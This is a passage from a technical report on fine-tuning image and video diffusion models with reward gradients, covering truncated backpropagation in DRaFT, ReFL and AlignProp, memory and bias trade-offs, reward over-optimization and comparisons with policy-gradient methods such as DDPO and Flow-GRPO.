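Gradient clipping, the standard remedy for exploding gradients, shrinks any gradient longer than a set maximum to that length. Clark and colleagues used clipping in all their experiments and tested seven thresholds from 0.001 to 1,000 while training on PickScore. For $K=50$, the strictest threshold improved training substantially and the loosest hindered it. For $K=1$, the threshold made almost no difference. Clipping helped the full-depth method but did not close the gap to the truncated one. The score of 0.3033 for $K=50$ may partly depend on the threshold they chose.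 They also used the same training settings for ReFL and every form of DRaFT, so a learning rate tuned for large depths might have narrowed the gap further.

Clipping shortens a gradient but can't correct its direction. Clark and colleagues measured the angle between the $K=1$ gradient and the gradients at greater depths, and found the two nearly perpendicular for $K$ above 30. The full-depth gradient is the exact direction of steepest increase in reward for the images in the batch, so it is surprising at first that a step along the $K=1$ gradient raises the reward faster.

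Part of the answer is that the full gradient is a sum, and the $K=1$ gradient is one of its terms. Suppose the last-step term has length 1 and the other 49 terms add up to a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. The angle between the last-step gradient and the full one is then about 88 degrees. A small move along the last-step gradient still raises the reward, because that term is part of the full gradient. Moving along the full gradient raises the reward much more per unit of movement, but only for very small moves. When a tiny change to the weights has an enormous effect on the output, that effect tends to change quickly as the weights move, so an update of practical size can overshoot. This is a likely explanation of the results, but the experiments don't isolate it.

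Another experiment points to the long backward chain as the cause. Clark and colleagues tried a version of Deterministic Policy Gradient, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from an intermediate state. They built the critic by adding LoRA weights to the reward model. The generator follows the critic's gradient at each step, so no gradient has to pass through the later steps. This method trains every step and outperformed full-depth DRaFT but did worse than the truncated versions. The critic predicted the final score poorly at the early, noisy steps.

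### The best depth in later experiments

The finding that one step is nearly enough comes from a single small image model. Later work also found that cutting the chain short helps, but did not settle whether one step is the right depth. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) applies truncated backpropagation to Wan2.1-1.3B, a text-to-video generator that samples in 25 steps during training. The reward comes from a frozen vision-language model that answers questions about each clip. Gradient checkpointing made it possible to backpropagate through the whole chain, but using only the last $K$ steps was substantially faster and gave better results. The trained generator scored 55.38 on VBench-2.0, an automatic video benchmark, against 52.99 for the base model.

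*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) gives evidence for a longer backward pass, though for a different training method that also carries a signal backward through the sampling steps. With 50-step sampling, reward scores rose as the backward pass lengthened, then levelled off once it covered roughly the last 10 to 15 steps. Cutting the pass short reduced the time per iteration from 83.8 seconds to between 39 and 57.

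The second result suggests that backpropagating through more of the final steps can be worth the extra computation, though neither result supports going back to all fifty.

### How one step's gradient changes the whole image

DRaFT-1 computes its gradient only at the last sampling step, when the image is almost finished. Fine-tuning still changes the image throughout sampling, rather than just retouching it at the end, because the sampler uses the same weights at every step.

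The two-step toy model from the first section illustrates this. In that model, $v_\theta(x) = \theta x$, both segments have length 0.5, the starting value is 1, and $\theta = 1$ gives a final value of 0.25. Suppose the reward is the final value itself. The last-step gradient is $-0.25$, so training lowers $\theta$, say to 0.9. If only the last step used the new weight, the final value would be $0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.275$. Since both steps use it, the final value is $0.55 \times 0.55 = 0.3025$, and the gain is about twice as large.

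In the toy model, the same change happens to help at both steps. A real network receives the step number as an input and could respond differently at different noise levels, so Clark and colleagues tested how their trained LoRA weights affected different parts of the chain. In one set of samples, they used the base model for the first part of the chain and switched the LoRA weights on for the last $M$ steps, with $M$ ranging from 2 to 50. The images barely changed when $M$ was small. The LoRA weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference, even though training had backpropagated through only the last few.

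In the opposite test, they used the LoRA weights for the first $M$ steps and then switched them off. Applying the trained weights in these early steps also improved the pictures. Both tests rely on comparing image grids by eye, without scores, so they show where the change happens but not how much reward each part of the chain contributes.

Last-step training affects the early steps as a side effect, because the gradient is computed only through the last step. Each training iteration samples with the current weights, so a harmful change at an early step would lower the finished image's reward, but the gradient would not include that step's contribution. How well last-step training handles layout therefore depends on whether improvements learned on nearly clean images carry over to noisy ones.

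After a longer DRaFT-LV run on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, the generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. A generator trained on only 45 animal names also applied the style it had learned to other subjects. Sometimes the model drew detailed pictures even for prompts that asked for simple ones.

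### The dispute over last-step training

Xu and colleagues and Clark and colleagues mainly disagree about whether training on the last step alone works. Xu and colleagues had rejected it as unstable, but Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-1 slightly outperformed ReFL and was simpler to implement, since it has no range of steps to choose. In their HPSv2 runs, DRaFT-1 scored 0.3467 and ReFL 0.3427, close enough that they elsewhere describe the two as performing similarly.

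The two groups trained in quite different ways, and several of the differences could matter:

- **Weights and precision.** Clark and colleagues trained LoRA weights in 32-bit precision with weight decay and clipping. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model in half precision, where small updates can vanish in rounding.
- **Loss.** DRaFT follows the reward alone, without ReFL's ReLU, small reward weight or denoising loss.
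- **Reward model.** ReFL's experiments used ImageReward, while DRaFT's used HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score.
- **Sampling.** ReFL trained with 40 steps and DRaFT with 50, so their last steps may start from different noise levels. ReFL also trained without guidance, but this seems not to matter, because adding guidance to ReFL left its HPSv2 score about the same.

The last step might also be fragile because the factor $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ in the one-step estimate is small near the clean image. The network has to change its prediction a lot to alter the picture noticeably at that step, and the same weight change can then have a much larger effect at early steps. Weight decay and clipping would limit this, while choosing the step at random would spread the training over several noise levels. Neither group changed these settings one at a time, which would have settled the cause.

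*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) compares a new method with ReFL and DRaFT, and passes the reward through a ReLU in both of these baselines "for stable training". This suggests that instability is a practical concern for direct-gradient methods in general, not just for last-step training.

The best evidence on the dispute comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained three flow-matching models with both methods on HPSv2.1 in 2026. Their scores are not comparable with the HPSv2 scores above.

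| Model | Base | ReFL | DRaFT-LV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.2881 | 0.3872 | 0.3818 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.3016 | 0.3930 | 0.3900 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-base | 0.2873 | 0.4272 | 0.4233 |

Last-step training worked on all three models, so it seems unlikely to be inherently unstable. Contrary to the ranking that Clark and colleagues reported, ReFL scored higher every time, by 0.003 to 0.005. These margins are so small that the choice between the last step and a random late step seems to have little effect on the training reward.

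The two methods differed more on GenEval, where FLUX.1-dev scored 63.3 before training, 65.9 after ReFL and 68.3 after DRaFT-LV. Most of DRaFT-LV's lead came from prompts with two objects, where it reached 86.4 percent, against 77.3 for ReFL and 76.5 for the base model. The early steps mostly decide composition, including whether both objects appear, so training at the last step alone can evidently improve the early steps too. DRaFT-LV helped less with spatial position, raising accuracy from 17.8 to 23.3 percent, while ReFL reached 22.3.

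## AlignProp: a random backpropagation depth and lower memory use

Prabhudesai and colleagues published AlignProp (Alignment by Backpropagation) in October 2023, the month after DRaFT. It follows the same procedure as DRaFT but draws a new truncation depth $K$ at random for each update, so some updates backpropagate through a few steps and others through nearly the whole chain. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests, random depths beat fixed depths of 1 and 10, whereas Clark and colleagues had got their best results with DRaFT from short depths.

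### From a terabyte to 15 gigabytes

Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that backpropagating through a fifty-step chain takes $50 \times 20 = 1{,}000$ GB of GPU memory. An ordinary training step of Stable Diffusion on a single image takes about 20 GB, and backpropagating through the chain means keeping the activations of 50 network calls. The GPU they used, an A100, comes with 40 or 80 GB.

The estimate is on the high side because part of the 20 GB doesn't grow with the number of sampling steps. The network's 800 million or so weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight take about 13 GB when stored as 32-bit numbers. The other 7 GB is activations, which are stored for every step, so the total is nearer 370 GB, still too much for one GPU.

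LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000, which Prabhudesai and colleagues say halves memory use, to about 500 GB. Memory use falls much less than the parameter count because the gradient still has to travel back through the frozen layers, and the backward pass needs many of their activations.

Gradient checkpointing provides most of the memory saving, reducing the total from 512 GB to 15 GB. If the program stores only the latent that enters each step, as DRaFT does, the latents for fifty steps take about 3 MB, since a Stable Diffusion latent for a 512-by-512 image contains 16,384 numbers. Peak memory then depends on one network call, the decoder and the reward model, and very little on the truncation depth.

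Backpropagating through more sampling steps still takes more time. Prabhudesai and colleagues say their method doubles the processing per training step, and expect the smaller number of updates to make up for it. Checkpointing itself adds less than that if a backward pass counts as two forward calls, as in the DRaFT comparison. At full depth, the work is then equivalent to 200 forward calls with checkpointing and 150 without it.

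Hugging Face later built a trainer based on the work of Prabhudesai and colleagues and added it to TRL, its library for training models on rewards. The documentation recommends a single A100 GPU. For smaller GPUs, it suggests turning off the random depth, which fixes $K$ at 1.

### Invertible sampling

A program can also avoid storing latents by recomputing them backwards. Ordinary DDIM doesn't allow this exactly. To recover $x_t$ from $x_{t-1}$, one would need the network's output at $x_t$, the very latent that is missing. EDICT, an invertible sampler from Wallace and colleagues, who also made DOODL, solves the problem by carrying two latents, $x$ and $y$, and updating each one with a network call on the other. In simplified form, a step is

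$$x' = a\,x + b\,\epsilon_\theta(y), \qquad y' = a\,y + b\,\epsilon_\theta(x').$$

Given $x'$ and $y'$, one can compute $\epsilon_\theta(x')$ and solve for $y$, then compute $\epsilon_\theta(y)$ and solve for $x$. The backward pass can therefore recompute each latent when needed, so memory use stays constant regardless of the chain's length.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tried EDICT in place of checkpointing. Training ran at half the speed and reached a lower HPSv2 reward, 2.95 against 3.30 (all HPSv2 scores in this section are multiplied by ten). The slowdown is probably because EDICT's second latent needs its own network call at every step. EDICT saves very little memory, since checkpointing stores only about 3 MB of latents. Clark and colleagues also chose checkpointing, using it in place of DOODL's invertible sampler when they reimplemented DOODL for their comparisons.

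The invertible route is slow. *You Only Look One Step* later measured the time and memory needed on an A100 to compute one gradient with respect to the starting noise of a latent diffusion model. DOODL took 27.2 seconds and used 18.6 GB. Solving a second differential equation for the gradient took 17.1 seconds and used 15.9 GB, while backpropagating through a single network call took 1.9 seconds and used 10.3 GB.

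### One image for every prompt

Once full backpropagation fitted on a GPU, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that it caused extreme mode collapse. Within two training epochs, the generator produced the same image for every prompt. They considered truncating backpropagation at a fixed depth, but worried that this would favour the last sampling steps and leave the model unable to learn effects that begin early in sampling. Instead, they drew the depth $K$ uniformly between 0 and 50 for each update.

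The average effect of this choice is easy to work out. Label each sampling step by its distance $k$ from the end, so that the last step has $k=0$ and the first has $k=49$. Let $g_k$ be the term that this step contributes to the full gradient. AlignProp's formula counts from zero, so an update with depth $K$ keeps the terms from $g_0$ to $g_K$. The term $g_k$ therefore appears only when $K$ is at least $k$, which happens with probability $1-k/50$. On average, the update is

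$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \sum_{k=0}^{49}\left(1-\frac{k}{50}\right) g_k.$$

(If $K$ must be a whole number from 0 to 50, the 50 in the fraction becomes 51.) The last step keeps its full weight, the step 25 places earlier keeps half, and the first step keeps 2 percent.

Random depth therefore works as a gradual truncation. In the earlier example of a gradient that grows by 10 percent at each step, the full gradient had a total size of 1,164, with 62 percent coming from the ten earliest sampling steps. With the tapering weights, the total falls to about 246 and the share of the ten earliest steps to 28 percent. Gradient clipping, which Hugging Face's trainer applies by default, reduces that share further because it shrinks the large gradients from deep backpropagation and leaves the small ones from shallow backpropagation unchanged. If clipping scaled every update to the same size, the ten earliest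 steps would supply less than 10 percent.

### Why the estimate is still biased

Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier work on recurrent networks for the claim that random truncation reduces the bias. That work is more demanding than the citation suggests. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, state that random truncation lengths alone still favour short-range effects. To remove the bias, one must also divide each contribution by the probability that it survives the truncation. In AlignProp's case this means multiplying $g_k$ by $50/(50-k)$ whenever it appears:

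$$\hat g_{\text{unbiased}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \frac{50}{50-k}\, g_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{unbiased}}] = \sum_{k=0}^{49} g_k.$$

AlignProp leaves out this factor, so its average update is the tapered sum above and not the true gradient.

Adding the factor would probably make training worse. The first sampling step's term would appear in about one update in 50, multiplied by 50. In the 10 percent example, that term has size 107, so it would become about 5,300 and dominate the update. Tallec and Ollivier keep their correction factors under control by relying on the influence of the past fading geometrically, as it does in many recurrent networks. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (Aicher, Foti and Fox, 2019) adjusts the truncation length to keep the bias within a chosen tolerance, and this method also needs gradients that decay geometrically.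 On Stable Diffusion, the gradients grow with depth instead. Either correction might suit the motion generators described earlier, whose gradients vanish.

An unbiased estimate would also be unsuitable for AlignProp because it would average to the full-depth gradient, and following that gradient made the model collapse. Random depth probably helps because it biases the gradient, including the early sampling steps but reducing their influence.

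Tallec and Ollivier demonstrate the risk of this bias on a small artificial problem. A single parameter helps in the short run but does more harm later, and all its effects reach the output within 23 steps. Truncated backpropagation diverged with lengths of 10 and 100 steps because its gradient had the wrong sign, and it converged only with 200. Their reweighted method, with an average length of 16, converged in all five runs. An image generator could face a similar conflict if a change to the weights improved texture in the late steps but damaged the layout in the early ones. A random depth would include the early damage in the update but undercount it.

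### The ablation

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 for 100 epochs and changed one design choice at a time. The base model scored 2.74 on the training prompts.

| Version | Mean HPSv2 (×10) |
|---|---|
| AlignProp: random depth, LoRA, DDIM, checkpointing | 3.30 |
| Fixed depth, $K=10$ | 3.14 |
| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 3.09 |
| Sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, instead of DDIM | 2.97 |
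| EDICT instead of checkpointing | 2.95 |
| Fixed depth, $K=1$ | 2.91 |

The random depth raised the score by 0.56. A fixed depth of 10 achieved about 70 percent of that gain, and a depth of 1 about 30 percent. AlignProp also raised the score on prompts outside the training set, from 2.86 to 3.32.

The comparison holds the number of epochs fixed, which favours deeper backpropagation. An update takes about 52 forward calls at $K=1$ and about 125 on average at random depth, by the same count as before. In the same computing time, the $K=1$ version could have made more than twice as many updates. The table also has no score for full-depth backpropagation, the method that collapsed.

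LoRA saved memory and also gave better results than training all the weights, possibly because it restricts how far the generator can move from the base model.

### The human comparison

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared AlignProp's images with those from other methods, all trained on HPSv2. They saw two images from each method for the same prompt and said either which images matched the text better or which had better quality. Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 responses for each question.

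| AlignProp compared with | Preferred for quality | Preferred for matching the text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |

With 500 independent responses, the sampling error would be about two percentage points, so chance does not explain these margins. They are weak evidence about depth, though, because the ReFL baseline differed from AlignProp in several ways at once. It scored a one-step estimate, used the noisier DDPM sampler and ran only 30 to 40 steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues write that human evaluation favoured drawing $K$ uniformly from 0 to 50, but their published results compare whole methods and contain no human judgments of AlignProp at different depths.

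### Switching the LoRA weights off

Prabhudesai and colleagues also switched off the trained LoRA weights over different ranges of sampling steps. In the early steps, the weights mainly changed what the picture showed, and in the late steps they changed its fine detail. This supports their decision to give the early steps some gradient.

AlignProp's evidence is a set of example images without scores. It also doesn't show that early steps need a gradient of their own, because in DRaFT's similar test, training through only the last few steps changed the early ones too.

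### Disagreement over the best depth

AlignProp and DRaFT both trained LoRA weights on HPSv2, starting from neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, so one would expect the same backpropagation depth to work best for both.

| | Prabhudesai and colleagues | Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Length of training | 100 epochs | 10,000 updates |
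| HPSv2 (×10), base model | 2.74 | 2.70 |
| $K=1$ | 2.91 | 3.47 |
| $K=10$ | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Full depth | Collapse within two epochs | 3.03 |
| Best version | 3.30 (random depth) | 3.54 (DRaFT-LV) |

The prompts differ between the two columns, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, both groups found that full depth works badly. Their results conflict mainly over $K=1$, which added 0.17 to the score in one setup and 0.77 in the other, so its effect must depend heavily on training settings.

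Possible causes are the learning rate, which was five times as high in the AlignProp runs, and training length. Weight decay seems less likely, because Clark and colleagues report that it improved their results only slightly. The cause is unknown because neither group tested its depths at the other's settings.

*You Only Look One Step* gives AlignProp some support. Its 2025 experiments trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,000 updates on 45 animal prompts, with a learning rate of 0.0004, the same as in DRaFT's small runs. Training at $K=1$ became unstable after a while, which the paper attributes to a failure to generalize to the early steps. The 2026 comparison is evidence against AlignProp's approach, since last-step training worked there on newer flow-matching models.

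The video and adjoint-matching results described earlier favour backpropagating through only part of the sampling chain. VADER, developed by much of the AlignProp team, extended the approach to video generators in 2024.

### Two explanations for the failure at full depth

Clark and colleagues attribute the problems with full backpropagation to exploding gradients. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute them to over-optimization, in which the full gradient raises the reward so efficiently that the generator soon exploits the reward model's flaws. Exploding gradients should make training erratic and leave the reward low, as in DRaFT's full-depth run, whereas over-optimization should produce a high reward but bad images.

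AlignProp doesn't report the reward when it describes the collapse, so its description doesn't show which explanation is right. The reward model also matters. A generator that always draws the same beautiful picture can score very well on the LAION aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt. It should score poorly on HPSv2, so the same collapse under HPSv2 would suggest failed training more than a successful exploit.

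The shortcut method in *You Only Look One Step* helps separate the two problems. It picks one random step for each update and ignores how that step's output alters the network's predictions at later steps, which removes the product of Jacobians. Its gradients stayed about the same size at every depth. Training took about half as long as with AlignProp's random depth and converged faster, which suggests that the large gradients were an obstacle.

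The same method still led to reward hacking, most visibly on the aesthetic score, where the generator lost variety and converged on a few high-scoring images. Random depth didn't prevent over-optimization either. Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped training on the aesthetic score at the seventh epoch to keep the images matched to their prompts. Exploding gradients and over-optimization therefore seem to be separate problems, and a method that fixes the gradients still needs a way to limit over-optimization.

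## Reward gradients compared with policy-gradient reinforcement learning

The main argument for direct-gradient methods is speed. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method and its main rival in 2023. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that AlignProp was 25 times faster than DDPO. Some speedup is expected because a reward gradient shows how to change every pixel to improve the reward, while DDPO receives only one number per image. The size of the speedup depends on the reward, the target score, and whether speed is measured in images or hours.

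### How DDPO learns from scores alone

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which treats each denoising step as an action and rewards only the finished image.

DDPO needs a sampler that adds fresh noise. In the template $x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\epsilon_\theta + c_t\epsilon$ from the first section, a positive $c_t$ makes the next latent a Gaussian variable with mean $\mu_\theta = a_t x_t + b_t\epsilon_\theta$ and standard deviation $c_t$. Nobody can easily compute the probability of a whole image under a diffusion model, but the log-probability of one step is simple:

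$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2}{2c_t^2} + \text{const}.$$

DDPO generates an image, keeps all its latents, and estimates the gradient of the average reward as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right].$$

Each policy-gradient update moves the network's predictions toward the latents that the sampler drew, and further when the image scored well. If the program first subtracts the average score, the update moves predictions away from the latents of images that scored below average. Each term of the gradient involves one network call with $x_t$ held constant, so no gradient passes between steps or through the reward model.

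A second version of DDPO reuses each batch of images for several updates. It multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that made the image, and clips this ratio to keep the weights from moving too far on old data. In Black and colleagues' tests, this version did slightly better than the first, and both beat reward weighting, which ReFL's developers had also tried.

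### Two estimates of one gradient

A one-step generator shows why a policy gradient needs many images. Let $x = \mu + s\epsilon$, where $x$ has $d$ values, $s$ is a fixed standard deviation, and training adjusts the mean $\mu$.

The pathwise estimate differentiates the reward through this formula:

$$\nabla_\mu \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla r(\mu + s\epsilon)].$$

The policy-gradient estimate differentiates the probability instead. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

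$$\nabla_\mu \int p_\mu(x)\, r(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}[\, r(x)\, \nabla_\mu \log p_\mu(x) \,] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x)\, \frac{\epsilon}{s} \right].$$

The pathwise and policy-gradient estimates both average to the true gradient, but single samples can be far from it. Suppose the reward is $r(x) = a \cdot x$, where $a$ is a vector of length 1. The true gradient is $a$. The pathwise estimate is $a$ whatever the noise, so one sample gives the gradient exactly.

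With $\mu = 0$, the policy-gradient estimate from one sample is $(a \cdot \epsilon)\,\epsilon$. If the first axis points along $a$, the squared length of this estimate is $\epsilon_1^2(\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \epsilon_d^2)$. The $\epsilon_1^4$ term averages 3 and each of the other $d-1$ terms averages 1, so the squared length averages $d+2$. Subtracting the squared length of the true gradient, which is 1, gives a total variance of $d+1$.

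A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 values, so the variance is 16,385. Averaging over 256 images reduces it to about 64, but the averaged estimate would typically still point about 83 degrees away from $a$. Getting within 45 degrees would take roughly 16,000 images.

### What the example leaves out

The example has an average reward of zero. If the average were $m$, the variance would grow by $d\,m^2/s^2$, which is more than 500,000 for an average aesthetic score near 5.7 and $s = 1$. Subtracting a baseline equal to the average reward removes this increase, and DDPO normalizes its rewards for that purpose. But no constant baseline brings the variance below $d+1$.

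Real sampling has many steps, and the final score reflects the noise from all of them. If each of $T$ steps adds its own mean and noise, and each mean is a separate parameter, the same calculation gives a variance of $Td+1$ times the squared gradient for each step, or about 819,000 times with fifty steps. If all the steps shared one mean, the ratio would be $d+1$ again. A diffusion model uses the same weights at every step but can respond differently at different noise levels, so it lies somewhere between these cases.

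Shared weights also reduce the number of directions in which training can move an image. If the parameters could shift the mean in only $k$ independent directions, including $a$, the variance would be $k+1$. The figure of 16,385 applies when every latent value can change independently, so it overstates the variance for a network whose weights affect many values together.

The linear reward favours the pathwise estimate. If the reward also had tiny ripples, from an added term $0.01\sin(20{,}000\, a\cdot x)$, the score would change by at most 0.01, but its slope would swing between about $-199$ and 201. The variance of the pathwise estimate would rise from zero to about 20,000, higher than that of the policy gradient, which would barely change. Real reward models are probably not that rough, but they may be rough enough to matter, since reusing one image's reward gradient on slightly re-noised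 copies made DRaFT unstable. Long sampling chains cause a similar problem by magnifying the pathwise gradient. A policy gradient avoids this because it does not require backpropagating through the chain.

The example therefore explains why reward gradients should need fewer images, but it can't predict how many fewer.

### The measured speedups

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO on the LAION aesthetic score, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, each scoring one image. This score came from DDPO's developers, who reran the experiment because their original aesthetic reward code had a bug.

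Clark and colleagues don't say whether "200 times faster" counts queries or time. If it counts queries, DRaFT reached a reward of 7.4 with fewer than 250 images, or about 62 updates of four images each. They also found that the methods improved the images at first but eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture. The factor of 200 therefore describes how quickly the reward rises, which can happen without the pictures getting better.

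Prabhudesai and colleagues ran AlignProp and DDPO on the same four A100 GPUs with the same batch size. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 (multiplied by ten, like the other HPSv2 scores here unless noted) in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The ratio is about 29, rather than the 25 they claim, but the low target score matters more than this discrepancy. Stable Diffusion 1.5 already scored 2.74 on the training prompts before fine-tuning, so the comparison covers a gain of 0.06, about a tenth of AlignProp's eventual gain. On the held-out prompts, the model scored 2.86 before fine-tuning, which is already above the target.

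The scores after 100 epochs give a better comparison:

| Method | HPSv2, training prompts | HPSv2, new prompts | Aesthetic, training animals | Aesthetic, new animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.74 | 2.86 | 5.73 | 5.64 |
| Reward weighting | 2.81 | 2.91 | 6.21 | 6.04 |
| DDPO | 2.87 | 2.93 | 7.18 | 6.82 |
| AlignProp | 3.30 | 3.32 | 8.94 | 8.71 |

On the training prompts, AlignProp raised HPSv2 by 0.56 and DDPO raised it by 0.13 in the same number of epochs, so AlignProp gained about four times as much. If the target score had been 3.0, DDPO would not have reached it within the 100 epochs, and a speed ratio could not have been calculated. The evidence supports a large advantage for reward gradients on HPSv2, but not a specific figure for its size.

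DDPO's aesthetic score of 7.18 is close to the 7.4 that its developers obtained, which suggests that Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the baseline fairly. Their own method's score of 8.94 is harder to interpret because they stopped aesthetic training early to keep images matched to prompts, so the highest-scoring generator may not be the most useful.

### Queries, GPU time and image quality

Black and colleagues plot reward against the number of reward queries because scoring becomes the bottleneck in many practical uses. This is the right measure when each score is expensive or takes a lot of computing time. With a judge that takes one second per image, 50,000 queries would take about 14 hours on one machine.

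A query also takes more computation in a direct-gradient method than in a policy-gradient method, because the reward model runs backward as well as forward. If the backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, each direct-gradient query takes three times as much reward computation. A 200-fold advantage in queries would then be about a 67-fold advantage in reward computation.

With a small reward model such as HPSv2, most of the time goes to the generator, and shallow backpropagation takes less generator time than policy-gradient methods. By the counting rule used for DRaFT, one DDPO image takes 50 forward calls to sample and the equivalent of at least 150 more to compute gradients for all 50 steps. DRaFT with $K=1$ needs the equivalent of 52, and AlignProp about 125 on average. GPU time is therefore the fairest single measure when the reward takes little compute, provided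 that both methods run on the same hardware, as they did in the AlignProp comparison.

Neither measure shows whether the images improved. In AlignProp's human comparison, workers preferred its images to DDPO's 82.4 percent of the time for quality and 63.6 percent of the time for matching the text. They preferred AlignProp to the base model before fine-tuning at nearly the same rates. DDPO's training thus produced no improvement that these workers could detect, probably because it had barely raised the reward. The section on collapse covers whether a faster method also exploits a flawed reward sooner.

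### When a policy gradient is the better tool

Some rewards have no useful derivative. JPEG file size is one example, because JPEG compression rounds numbers and the derivative of a rounded number is zero almost everywhere. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this reward. The generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained when they rewarded small files, and to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges when they rewarded large ones. Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG to get a usable derivative. A later section covers learned substitutes for other such rewards.

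In another experiment, LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a second program measured how much of the prompt the description covered. The prompts asked for animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. After training, the pictures matched their prompts much better but also became more cartoon-like, which was not requested. The improvement carried over to animals and activities outside the training set.

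That experiment also exposed a weakness of DDPO. The base model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have provided no successes to learn from. The model improved on it only because it was also learning from easier prompts. A reward gradient doesn't depend on some images scoring better than others, so it can in principle move the model toward the goal even when every image fails.

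Large reward models are another reason to prefer policy gradients. Differentiating a reward model requires holding its activations in memory, while policy-gradient training needs only its scores, so the reward model can run on another machine. Size alone doesn't rule out reward gradients, since ByteDance used ReFL to train generators with a 26-billion-parameter reward model.

Policy gradients can also be the better choice when sampling takes many steps or each step is computationally heavy. Computing the policy gradient for any step takes one network call, whereas DRaFT and AlignProp have to backpropagate through all the later steps to compute the gradient for an early one.

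### Flow-GRPO and its successors

Policy-gradient methods have changed a great deal since DDPO. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) credits Flow-GRPO with bringing GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) from language models to visual generation in 2025, and counts more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed. DanceGRPO, also from 2025, applies GRPO to diffusion and flow models.

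GRPO generates a group of $G$ images for each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

An image that scores above the group mean for its prompt gets a positive advantage, and the update makes its sampling steps more likely. In the one-step example, the group mean is the baseline that removes the $d\,m^2/s^2$ term. Each prompt has its own baseline, which matters because some prompts score higher than others whatever the generator does.

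Flow-matching models normally sample without fresh noise, so their steps have no probabilities to raise. Flow-GRPO adds the missing randomness. In this report's notation, with step length $h$ and noise strength $\kappa$, its update is

$$x_{t-1} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{\kappa^2 h}{2\sigma_t}\,\hat\epsilon + \kappa\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-\sigma_t)\,v_\theta.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary Euler step. The third removes slightly more of the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$, and the last replaces it with fresh noise. For small steps, the latents have the same distribution at every noise level as under ordinary sampling.

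Flow-GRPO can train directly on the GenEval score, which has no derivative. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, all with the same number of images per update.

| Method | Training steps | GenEval, overall | GenEval, position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Flow-GRPO | 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Flow-GRPO | 4,800 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
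| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| DGPO | 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| SGA-Flow-GRPO | 1,800 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The gain in position is far larger than DRaFT-LV's on FLUX.1-dev, which was from 17.8 to 23.3 percent. But DRaFT-LV trained on HPSv2.1, while these methods trained on the test's own score. The comparison shows what access to a non-differentiable reward can achieve, but not that policy gradients are better at layout in general.

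These methods still need a very large number of images. Yang and colleagues used 48 groups of 24 images and two updates per epoch. If the step counts in the table refer to updates, Flow-GRPO's 4,800 steps used about 2.8 million images. DRaFT's large runs used 160,000, but with a different reward and an older model.

Much of the newer work tries to determine how much each step contributed to the reward. Flow-GRPO gives every step of an image the same advantage, although early steps determine the layout and late steps the detail. G²RPO adds noise at only one randomly chosen step, so any difference in reward comes from that step. In the many-step example with separate parameters, this would cut the variance for that step from $Td+1$ to $d+1$. TreeGRPO starts several continuations from the same partly denoised image and compares their rewards. Liu and colleagues report that this made training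 2.4 times faster. DenseGRPO scores the one-step estimate at each step, as ReFL does, and uses the change in score as that step's reward.

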